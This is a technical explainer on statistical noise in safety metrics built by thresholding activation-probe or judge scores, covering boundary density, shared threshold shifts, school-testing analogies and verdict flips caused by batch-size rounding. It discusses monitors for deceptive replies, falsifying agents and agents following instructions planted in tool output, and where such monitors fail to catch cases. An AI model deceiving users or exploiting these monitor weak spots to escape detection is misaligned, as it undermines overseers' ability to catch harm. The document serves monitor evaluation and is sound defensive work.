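# Why safety metrics built by thresholding probe scores stay noisy near the boundary

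## Scores, thresholds and what it means to repeat a measurement

A safety monitor is a program that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or internal state for signs of harm, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a lie told to the user. Many monitors give each input a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. Evaluators then report the share of inputs flagged, and use it to compare models or to decide whether a monitor is good enough to deploy.

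The share changes when the measurement is repeated. Part of the change is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Another part comes from inputs that score so close to the threshold that a tiny change in score alters which side of it they fall on. Some of this noise remains however large the test set is. To tell the two apart, one has to know what the monitor computes and which step was repeated.

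### From activations to a flag

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it processes. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and returns a score. It adds very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind already runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

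The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight per activation. For each token it multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products, written θ·a for a weight vector θ and an activation vector a. A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for pooling the token values into one number. Averaging is common; McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared it with five alternatives, among them the highest token value and the value at the last token alone. After adding a constant b, the probe passes the result through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

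score = σ(average of θ·a over the tokens + b)

Training adjusts θ and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The flag is 1 if the score is greater than the threshold t and 0 otherwise, so an input that scores exactly t passes.

Every step before thresholding is continuous, so a small change in the activation produces a small change in the score. The threshold then turns the score into a binary flag. With t = 0.5, scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001 produce different flags, while 0.5001 and 0.99 produce the same one.

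### Three monitors

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt a widely copied deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe is trained on short factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and it scores a reply by averaging over the reply's tokens. The threshold is meant to be set so that the probe flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public set of harmless everyday instructions. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the replies, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' averages. Correcting this changed only the threshold, but the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

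McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe takes its input from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team trained it on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on outside datasets, most of them written by people. Their best probe catches about 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flags 1% of the low-stakes ones.

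A monitor can score a model's responses without looking inside the model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and had a second language model, the judge, label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. These ordered labels form a three-valued score, and the threshold determines whether partial compliance counts as safe or unsafe. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled 10.9% of responses partial and 5.9% fully compliant, so the share of unsafe responses is 5.9% if partial compliance counts as safe and 16.8% if it counts as unsafe. The moderation model Qwen3Guard offers the same choice through two modes. Its strict mode treats "controversial" cases as unsafe, while its loose mode treats them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

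### Flag rates and rankings

Four quantities summarise how a monitor does on a test set. The flag rate is the share of all inputs whose score exceeds the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and the true positive rate (TPR) the share of harmful inputs flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful input outscores a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Take ten inputs, four of them harmful:

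| Input | Truth | Score | Flag at t = 0.51 | Flag at t = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.63 | yes | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.50 | no | yes |
| E | harmless | 0.49 | no | yes |
| F | harmful | 0.48 | no | yes |
| G | harmless | 0.35 | no | no |
| H | harmless | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | harmless | 0.14 | no | no |
| J | harmless | 0.06 | no | no |

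At a threshold of 0.51, the monitor flags three of the ten inputs, so the flag rate is 30%, the TPR is 2 out of 4 and the FPR is 1 out of 6. If the threshold is 0.04 lower, the monitor flags six inputs, the flag rate doubles to 60%, the TPR rises to 4 out of 4 and the FPR rises to 2 out of 6. The AUROC is 0.875 at either threshold because its calculation doesn't use a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful input scores higher than the harmless one, which is 21 of the 24 pairs formed from four harmful and six harmless inputs. Adding 0.04 to every score and leaving the threshold at 0.51 would change the flags in the same way as lowering the threshold. It would not change the AUROC, because the inputs would stay in the same order.

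Real monitors show the same gap between ranking and flagging. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by tool-using agents, a probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, but it detects 56.8% of the falsifying trajectories at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%. The gap is wider in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), which describes a probe meant to predict whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in its tools' output. That probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the threshold Gao had fixed for a 5% false-alarm limit.

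Some researchers therefore avoid reporting a single operating point. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call the TPR at one FPR "too noisy" and average the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but an operator still has to pick one threshold and accept the flag rate it produces.

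### What a run repeats

A run is one repetition of the measurement, but the term is unclear unless we specify what was repeated. In metrology, the science of measurement, the international vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one that includes the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location. A note adds that a condition is a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a French teaching page, uses a different term, "intermediate precision", when the repetitions include new calibrations. For a safety monitor, there are at least six things to repeat.

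| Repeated step | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing new inputs | the test inputs | model, probe or judge, threshold |
| Rerunning inference | rounding errors in the activations | inputs, probe, threshold |
| Sampling new responses | the text the model writes, and so its score | prompts, model, probe or judge, threshold |
| Judging again | the judge's label | prompts, responses, judge model, threshold |
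| Retraining the probe | the probe's weights, and so every score | test inputs, model, usually the training examples |
| Resetting the threshold | the calibration set (the data that fix the threshold), and so t | probe, test inputs, all scores |

Published experiments fall into different rows, though the rows can overlap. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, kept probes and inputs fixed and reran the language model with other batch sizes and number formats, which alter how the hardware rounds. When the model was also generating text, a rounding difference sometimes changed the next token, and the probes then scored different responses in the two runs. Larsen sampled new responses by varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 7B also gave five byte-identical responses to each of 154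 prompts, so for these prompts only the judging was repeated. The judge still labelled the responses inconsistently for nine of them.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and saw substantial variation between seeds. They also chose thresholds by minimising error on validation data, so retraining a probe can change its threshold too, in which case two rows of the table change at once. Khatri retrained all the probes with the same seed on the same stored activations and reproduced every accuracy figure exactly. Exact agreement is expected when the seed and activations stay the same, so it doesn't show how much a different seed would change the probe.

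Error bars are ambiguous in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues compute their 95% intervals by training each probe three times and testing it on the same inputs. Larsen's interval of 16.0% to 21.1%, for the share of prompts on which Gemma 3 12B's label varied, shows how that share might have differed with another sample of 876 prompts. Both are valid 95% intervals, but they are not interchangeable, and a reader who sees only the bars on a chart cannot tell which kind they are.

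### The ordinary case

Suppose the probe and the threshold are fixed and somebody draws n fresh inputs, independently, from one source. Let R be the probability that an input from this source scores above t. Each flag is then a draw that equals 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise, and such a draw has variance R(1−R). The variances of independent draws add, so the number of flags has variance nR(1−R). Dividing the count by n turns it into a share and divides the variance by n²:

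variance of the measured flag rate = R(1−R)/n

The standard deviation of a measured flag rate follows the binomial formula. If the true flag rate is 5% and the test set has 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, and four times as many inputs would halve it. The same formula applies to the FPR, counting only harmless inputs, and to the TPR, counting only harmful ones, so the sample is often much smaller. With 38 harmful inputs and a true TPR of 50%, the measured TPR has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

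The formula does not depend on how far the scores are from the threshold. Suppose half of one source's inputs score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while another source's inputs all score very close to 0.5, half above and half below. At t = 0.5, both sources have R = 50%, and their measured flag rates are equally noisy. Having many borderline inputs therefore adds no noise as long as the probe and threshold stay fixed.

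It also doesn't matter if inference adds a little noise to each score, provided the noise is independent from input to input. Each flag is still a yes-or-no draw, and R now averages over the noise as well as the inputs. But Gao points out that an agent may produce several rows of data for one task, and that these repeated rows are not independent samples. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks can give much less information than 1,000 separate tasks.

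One of these conditions fails when a team retrains the probe or re-estimates the threshold between measurements, or scores the same inputs twice and looks at the difference. R itself may then change, or the binomial formula may describe a different kind of variation from the one the team wants to measure, and the number of inputs near the threshold starts to affect how noisy the metric is.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

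More test inputs, more training data and more runs each remove different kinds of noise, so if noise persists after one of them, another may still reduce it.

Enlarging the test set does not reduce noise from training or calibration. If two training seeds yield probes whose true flag rates are 4% and 6%, a million test inputs will measure each rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the two-point gap will remain. Estimating a threshold from a small calibration set causes the same kind of error, because the same misplaced threshold is applied to every test input. Retraining or recalibrating several times and averaging the results can reduce this noise.

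Collecting more training data has nearly the opposite effect. The binomial error R(1−R)/n depends on the size of the test set, so training the probe on ten times as many examples doesn't remove it. The noise from sampling responses also remains. If a model refuses a prompt on half of its attempts, training the monitor better doesn't change that. Someone who can only collect training data would count both as irreducible, though fresh test inputs readily reduce them.

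Averaging over runs removes only the noise that varies between runs. Rerunning inference a hundred times on the same 500 prompts gives an average close to the flag rate for those prompts. If the true rate across the source of the prompts is 5%, that average is still typically about one percentage point off. Whether this gap counts as an error depends on which rate the metric is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. The hundred reruns are enough for the fixed set, but the wider population requires new prompts.

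A persistent offset may also not be noise. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. More calibration data would place such a threshold more precisely for inputs like those in the calibration set, but would not guarantee that inputs in use are like them.

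## How many inputs lie near the threshold and how that sets the noise

Suppose a team repeatedly measures the flag rate R on the same n inputs while varying something else, such as the hardware's rounding, the probe's training seed or the threshold. The noise between runs then depends on how many inputs score near the threshold, how far the scores move relative to it, and whether they move together. The binomial variance R(1−R)/n doesn't apply here because it describes variation from drawing different inputs.

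### The variance on fixed inputs

Let Fᵢ equal 1 if the monitor flags input i in a given run and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability of a flag across runs. The flag rate in one run is the sum of the Fᵢ divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between its members, so

variance of the flag rate = (1/n²) × [sum of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + sum of cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all i ≠ j]

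The covariance of two inputs is positive if the monitor tends to flag them in the same runs, and zero if flagging one doesn't change the chance of flagging the other.

An input that the monitor always flags, or never flags, has pᵢ(1−pᵢ) = 0 and adds nothing to the variance of the flag rate. The value of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, for an input with even odds of being flagged, and about a twenty-fifth of that for an input with a 99% chance. If 900 of 1,000 inputs never change and the other 100 behave like independent coin tosses, the 900 affect the variance only by increasing n. The variance is then 25/1,000², which gives the flag rate a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

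An input can have a pᵢ far from 0 and 1 even if none of its scores fall near the threshold. If a model refuses a prompt on half of its attempts and complies on the rest, its responses may score 0.1 or 0.9, with nothing in between. The variance formula still holds because it uses only the flags, but the approximations below don't, because they assume that scores move by small amounts.

On a large test set, the metric's variance depends mainly on the covariances. The variance is the sum of n single-input terms and n(n−1) covariance terms, divided by n². The single-input terms' contribution therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but if the average covariance is c, the covariance terms contribute about c however large n is. An average covariance of just 0.0004 leaves a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points even on a very large test set.

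Covariances can also be negative. A monitor that flags the top 5% of scores in each batch may flag different inputs in each run, but its flag rate is 5% every time. The negative covariances then cancel the single-input terms exactly.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, applied the same decomposition to the errors of image classifiers trained many times. Any variance beyond the single-input terms must come from covariance between errors on different images. For one short training schedule, the single-input terms alone gave a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, against a measured 0.56. Jordan also proved that the excess variance, multiplied by n/(n−1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance that would remain on an unlimited test set. The proof requires only that each error be a yes-or-no event, so it also applies to flags. A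 team that saves every verdict from several runs can therefore estimate how much of its noise a larger test set would remove.

### When each score moves on its own

To connect the variance to the scores, suppose that each input has an underlying score s and that a run adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each input. This is independent noise. The monitor then flags the input with probability

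p = Φ((s − t)/σ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. With σ = 0.05, the contribution of an input falls off quickly with its distance from the threshold:

| Distance above the threshold | Probability of a flag | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 84% | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 97.7% | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Inputs at equal distances above and below the threshold contribute equally. If inputs are spread evenly around the threshold, those within one σ of it contribute 73% of the total, and those within two σ contribute 97%.

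The boundary density f(t) measures how crowded this region is. It is the probability density of scores at the threshold, so the share of inputs within a small distance h on either side is about 2h·f(t). If the density is roughly flat over the few σ that matter, the average of p(1−p) over all inputs is

f(t) × σ × ∫ Φ(u)(1−Φ(u)) du = f(t)σ/√π

The integral has a simple meaning. Φ(u)(1−Φ(u)) is the probability that one standard normal draw falls below u and a second falls above it. Adding this up over all u gives half the average distance between two draws. The difference between two draws has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is 2/√π, and half of that is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Dividing the average contribution by n gives

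variance from independent noise ≈ f(t)σ/(n√π)

The monitor flags an input in one of two runs but not the other with probability 2p(1−p). The same integral then gives the share of inputs whose verdict flips between the two runs, which is 2f(t)σ/√π.

If scores run from 0 to 1 with f(t) = 1, 10% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the threshold. With σ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the variance is about 0.0000282 and the standard deviation is 0.53 percentage points. Two runs disagree on 5.6% of the inputs, or about 56, but the standard deviation is small because the flips go in both directions and partly cancel. If each of the 56 flips is equally likely to add or remove a flag, the net change is typically √56, or about 7.5 inputs. That is 0.75 percentage points, the expected size for a difference between two runs that each have a standard deviation of 0.53.

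When each run uses fresh inputs, the binomial variance of the flag rate already includes noise in the scores. At a flag rate of 20%, that variance is 0.16/n. Score noise contributes 0.028/n, and the draw of inputs contributes the remaining 82%. Rerunning the monitor on fixed inputs shows only the score noise.

### When all scores move together

Now suppose that every score in a run rises by the same amount δ. The monitor starts to flag the inputs that previously scored between t − δ and t, which make up a share f(t)δ of the total. Lowering the threshold by δ has the same effect. If this shared shift varies between runs with standard deviation τ, then

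variance from a shared shift ≈ f(t)²τ²

The change in the flag rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With f(t) = 1 and τ = 0.02, a typical shift changes the verdict on 20 of 1,000 inputs, or on 2,000 of 100,000, and the flag rate moves by 2 percentage points in both cases.

| Inputs | Standard deviation from independent noise (points) | Standard deviation from a shared shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
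| 100 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 2 |

The two sources of noise contribute equally at n = σ/(√π·f(t)τ²), which is only about 70 inputs here. On 1,000 inputs, their combined standard deviation is 2.07 points, so removing the independent noise would hardly reduce it.

The shared shift does this while changing fewer verdicts. If the shifts in two runs are independent and Gaussian, the runs disagree on an average of 2f(t)τ/√π of the inputs, or 2.3%, compared with 5.6% for independent noise. But within any pair of runs, all these flips go in the same direction, so none cancel. The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to the stability of the flag rate. Counting the flips in each direction helps distinguish the two kinds of noise. For example, 28 new flags and 28 lost ones suggest independent noise, while 23 new flags and no lost ones suggest a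 shared shift.

Crowding near the threshold also matters more for a shared shift than for independent noise. Doubling the density f(t) doubles the metric's standard deviation under a shared shift but raises it by only 41% under independent noise, where the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of f(t).

These results don't depend on the units of the score. Some monitors report the value before the logistic function is applied, which stretches the scale fourfold around a score of 0.5. The density there falls from 1 to 0.25, while σ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, so f(t)σ stays the same. The boundary densities of two monitors are therefore comparable only if their scores share a scale, but the products f(t)σ and f(t)τ are comparable even if they don't.

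### Gaps, peaks and rare flags

The approximations use the density at a single point, but noise reaches some distance to either side. They can fail if the density changes sharply within that distance.

If the threshold lies in a gap, with no inputs within 0.1 of it and a density of 1 beyond, then f(t) = 0 and both formulas give zero. With σ = 0.05, inputs at the edges of the gap still cross the threshold occasionally, but the true standard deviation from independent noise on 1,000 inputs is only 0.09 percentage points, which is small enough to ignore. A shared shift with τ = 0.02 would have to be five standard deviations from its mean to move any input across the threshold. However, raising every score by 0.15 would add 5 percentage points to the flag rate.

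If there is a gap in the scores, it is the best place for the threshold. Khatri attributes the stability of probes under rounding noise to their well-separated boundaries, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they run at low false positive rates on harder inputs. The gap also has to exist for the inputs that the monitor scores in use. A benchmark of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests may show a gap that ambiguous requests would fill.

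When the threshold sits on a narrow peak, the formula has the opposite problem and overestimates the noise. Suppose 30% of inputs form a bell-shaped cluster centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and all the others are far away. The density at the threshold is then about 6. For σ = 0.05, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points on 1,000 inputs. This is impossible, because each input adds at most 0.25 to the variance of the count, so 300 borderline inputs can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.87 points. The exact figure is 0.83. The formula is too high because it assumes the density stays at 6 across the whole reach of the noise, but the peak is narrower than that.

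No such limit applies to the effect of a shared shift on the flag rate. For τ = 0.02, the formula gives 12 points, and the exact value for this cluster is 8.7, about ten times the effect of the independent noise. If both act at once, the independent noise spreads the cluster out, and the shared shift then moves the rate by only 4.2 points. The effect of a shared shift therefore depends on the density of the scores with their noise included, which is also what a histogram of one run shows.

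Safety monitors usually flag few inputs, since operators can tolerate only a few false alarms. Suppose the flag rate is 1% and f(t) = 0.1, with the density falling above the threshold. On 1,000 inputs, σ = 0.05 gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 points and τ = 0.02 gives 0.2. These are much smaller than the 0.53 and 2 points in the main example, but each is about a fifth of the flag rate. The monitor flags only about ten inputs, and two runs disagree on five or six inputs, so more than a quarter of those flagged in one run would not be flagged in the next.

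A sloping density also produces a constant offset. More inputs lie just below the threshold than just above it, so independent noise pushes more inputs above the threshold than below it. If the density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 0.1 of score, noise with σ = 0.05 raises a 1% flag rate to about 1.13%. The offset is the same in every run, so comparing runs would not reveal it.

For a shared shift, the relative change in the rate is about τ·f(t)/R. How this behaves as the threshold gets stricter depends on the tail of the distribution. If the density above the threshold decays exponentially, the ratio f(t)/R is constant. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the ratio keeps rising. The next table shows what happens to the false positive rate when all scores in such a distribution rise by a tenth of their standard deviation:

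| FPR before | FPR after | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 8% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 | 19% |
| 1% | 1.30% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.04 | 39% |

Whether the strictest threshold is the most or least stable depends on whether the operator cares about absolute or relative changes in the flag rate. The change of 0.04 points is too small to see on a chart of flag rates, but an operator who has hired enough reviewers for 1,000 false alarms a day would face about 1,390.

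### Estimating the boundary density

The simplest estimate of f(t) comes from one bar of a histogram, centred on the threshold. Count the inputs in a bin of width w and divide by the number of inputs and by the width:

estimated f(t) = (inputs within w/2 of t)/(n·w)

If 100 of 1,000 inputs score within 0.05 of the threshold, the estimated density of scores there is 100/(1,000 × 0.1) = 1. The false positive rate depends on the density of harmless inputs at the threshold and the true positive rate on the density of harmful ones, and the two densities may be very different.

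A narrow bin contains few inputs, and an estimate based on k inputs has a relative error of roughly 1/√k. A wide bin gives a steadier estimate, but it includes scores where the density may be very different from the density at the threshold. The table gives the expected estimate and its standard deviation for 1,000 inputs, first for evenly spread scores with a density of 1 and then for the narrow cluster described above, where the true density is 5.98.

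| Bin width | Evenly spread scores | Narrow cluster on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.31 | 5.92 ± 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.22 | 5.74 ± 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 2.96 ± 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |

For the cluster, the widest bin produces the most precise estimate but also the least accurate, at about an eighth of the true density. The error bar doesn't show this inaccuracy because it measures only sampling variation. Comparing several bin widths can help detect the problem, since an estimate that keeps rising as the bin narrows indicates a peak, and one that falls towards zero indicates a gap.

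If the density slopes near the threshold, centring the bin there also makes the estimate more accurate, because the errors on the two sides largely cancel. In a bin that starts or ends at the threshold, the errors all go in the same direction. Plotting software usually puts bin edges at round numbers, and thresholds are often round numbers too, so the default histogram may have to be shifted by half a bin.

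A bin can be empty even when the true density there is above zero. If none of 1,000 inputs falls in the bin, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a bin of width 0.02, that means a density of up to 0.15.

A shared shift of typical size τ can change the flags on inputs within about τ of the threshold, so a sensible bin width is 2τ, centered on the threshold. One can also skip the density estimate and recompute the flag rate with the threshold raised by τ and then lowered by τ. Half the difference between the two rates estimates f(t)τ, the standard deviation of the flag rate due to the shared shift. This takes a few seconds on stored scores and requires no new model runs, but it does require a value for τ, which one can get only by repeating training or calibration.

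### The same problem in school testing

Education researchers have worked with this kind of metric for decades. Many American states judged schools by "percent proficient", the share of pupils who score at or above a cut-off on a state test. Education Week (2004) gives the example of a school with 42% of its pupils proficient and a target of 44%. If the state had set the cut-off one point lower on the 50-point test, at least 45% would have been proficient and the school would have met its target. One point in 50 is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so 3% of pupils in that interval imply a boundary density of 1.5, a little above the value in the main example.

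The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* describes how large changes in pupils' performance can leave the percentage rated proficient almost unchanged if few pupils score near the cut-off. Similarly, a flag rate may stay stable while probe scores change, because the changes are happening away from the threshold.

The closest match to the shared shift comes from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each round of PISA reuses some questions from earlier rounds to place new results on the old scale. This placement is uncertain, and an error in it moves every score in the same direction. The uncertainty is called the "link error", and the OECD lists its values in *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019). For comparisons with the 2018 round, they range from 1.51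 points (science since 2015) to 7.77 points (reading since 2003).

To estimate how link error affects the share of students below a cut-off, OECD statisticians draw 500 random shifts from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the link error. They add each shift to the students' scores, recompute the share, and take the standard deviation of the 500 shares. This standard deviation differs between countries, and between boys and girls within a country, because it depends on the density of scores around the cut-off. The same simulation works for a probe. It needs no bin width, and it handles peaks and gaps correctly because it uses the actual scores.

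The statisticians leave out the link error when they report the gap between boys' and girls' scores or the spread of scores. Like AUROC, the gap and the spread stay the same when every score moves by the same amount.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in science averages 258 points across OECD countries, and that about three-quarters of students reach the baseline level. If scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 101 points, and about 0.32% of students fall within each score point at the baseline. The link errors for science in the 2018 round, 1.51 to 4.01 points, would then move the share below the baseline by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Only 7% of students reach the highest levels, where scores are sparser. A link error of 4.01 points would move that share by only about 0.5 percentage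 points, but this is 8% of the share, compared with 5% for the share below the baseline.

Work on the questions that link two tests shows most clearly why the shift doesn't average out over thousands of students. *Sampling of Common Items* (Michaelides and Haertel, 2004) points out that test makers choose these questions from a larger pool of suitable ones, and that another choice would have produced a slightly different conversion between the tests. Testing more students measures the difficulty of the chosen questions more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation that comes from choosing them. *Selection of Common Items as an Unrecognized Source of Variability* (2014) also reports that equally appropriate sets of questions lead to different conversions even when the error from sampling students is negligible.

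In the statewide test that Michaelides and Haertel analysed, the choice of questions caused about as much error in the conversion as the sampling of pupils did. The standard formula counted only the sampling of pupils, so it missed about half the variation. For a single pupil's score, both errors were small compared with ordinary measurement error, which is the chance variation in a pupil's performance on a given day. In a group's results, measurement error and the error from sampling pupils both shrink as the group grows, so the choice of questions can become the largest source of error.

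## Rerunning the same probe on the same inputs

Two runs can give different scores even if the model, probe, threshold and inputs stay the same and the model always writes the most probable token (greedy decoding, or temperature 0). The measurement uses no random numbers, but the hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. This usually has a tiny effect on the flag rate if the probe reads the prompt. Individual verdicts change much more often if it reads text that the model generates during the run.

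### How the order of addition changes an activation

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. The bfloat16 format, which is common for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually keep more digits while adding and round at the end, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

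A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the processor splits up long sums. The activations for one prompt therefore depend slightly on how many other requests are in its batch. Khatri found that, in bfloat16, changing the batch size typically changed the activations at the end of a prompt by about 1% of their size in two models with 8 billion parameters, and by 0.5% in a smaller one. For the two larger models, the change was about eight times smaller in float16, which keeps three more binary digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar ratio for model outputs, with the probability of the top token varying roughly 5 to 11 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16.

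### Khatri's experiment

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Khatri ran them with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats, the third being the more precise float32. The probes were trained either to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or to tell spam from ordinary text messages. Khatri trained 768 probes across three designs, four layers and four reading positions. The positions were the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

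To count verdict flips, Khatri applied each probe trained on float32 activations from the final layer to pairs of runs on the same examples. The runs in each pair differed in batch size, number format or both. At each position, 174 pairs gave 488,070 comparisons.

| Token the probe reads | Flips, all examples | Flips, matching text | Flips, diverged text | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
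| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

An example counts as diverged if the two runs chose different tokens at any position Khatri logged. The flip rate in the fourth column starts low because some of the diverged examples were still identical at the 5th token and diverged later.

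About one in 1,300 verdicts (0.076%) flips between runs at the prompt, and one in 36 flips at the 20th generated token. By that token, about a fifth of the examples had diverged between runs, and these account for 96% of the flips there.

### From a near-tie to a different score

A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and under greedy decoding it writes the token with the highest one. A rounding difference can then change a verdict in five steps:

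1. A different batch size changes the order of some additions, and with it the last digits of the activations.
2. The logits change slightly.
3. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the runner-up may move ahead, and the model writes a different token.
4. The model reads its own output when choosing the next token, so the rest of the text may differ too.
5. A probe reading a later token now receives the activations of a different text, and its score can change by far more than a rounding error.

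Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured the third step. They ran Qwen3 0.6B in bfloat16, generating up to 128 tokens per prompt. When they repeated the run with an identical set-up, none of 60 responses changed. When they processed the prompts in batches of four instead of singly, 104 of 150 responses changed. They also tried padding the prompts with filler tokens and checking several guessed tokens in one pass, a common way to speed up generation. In all 296 responses that diverged across the three changes, the top two logits at the first different token were within 0.375 of each other, which makes the top token at most 1.45 times as probable as the runner-up. Gaps that small occurred at 10.9% of positions, or about 14 times in an average response of 125 tokens.

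The jump in the fifth step is visible in Khatri's activations. Rounding alone changed the activations in an early layer by about 0.3% of their size. Once the two runs were processing different tokens, the difference was about as large as the activations themselves.

How often this happens depends on the number format. The next table shows the effect of changing only the batch size:

| Format | First generated token differs | 20th token differs | Probe verdict flips at the prompt | Probe verdict flips at token 20 |
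|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |

In bfloat16, rerunning an input is about 15 times as likely to change the model's first token as the probe's classification, even though both depend on the same activations. The model's top two tokens, out of roughly 100,000, are often nearly tied, whereas most inputs score far from the probe's single threshold.

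The format hardly affects what happens after the texts diverge. For every type of change that made texts diverge, between 12.5% and 15.8% of the diverged examples flipped at the 20th token. The boundary density therefore predicts flips well only while the text is the same in both runs, when scores move only slightly. After the texts diverge, an input can flip even if its first score was far from the threshold.

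### Why the flips nearly cancel

At the 20th generated token, 6,671 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative. That is 13,484 flips, but the net change is 142, or 0.03% of all comparisons.

One would expect this balance if both runs flag any given input with the same probability p, because a flip then has probability p(1−p) in each direction. This is true even for a monitor that flags very few inputs. Any single pair of runs will still show some net change. Khatri's two test sets have 935 examples on average, so a flip rate of 2.76% means about 26 flips. If each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the number of correct verdicts, accuracy moves up or down by about 0.43 points on average, compared with the 0.31 points Khatri measured.

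Neither figure fully rules out a shared shift. Khatri's flip counts combine all pairs of runs, so an upward shift in one pair and a downward shift in another would also cancel. Accuracy can also stay the same despite a shift. If positive and negative examples are equally common near the threshold, lowering it slightly raises the flag rate but adds as many correct flags as false alarms. Counting the flips in each direction separately for each pair of runs would show whether a shared shift occurs.

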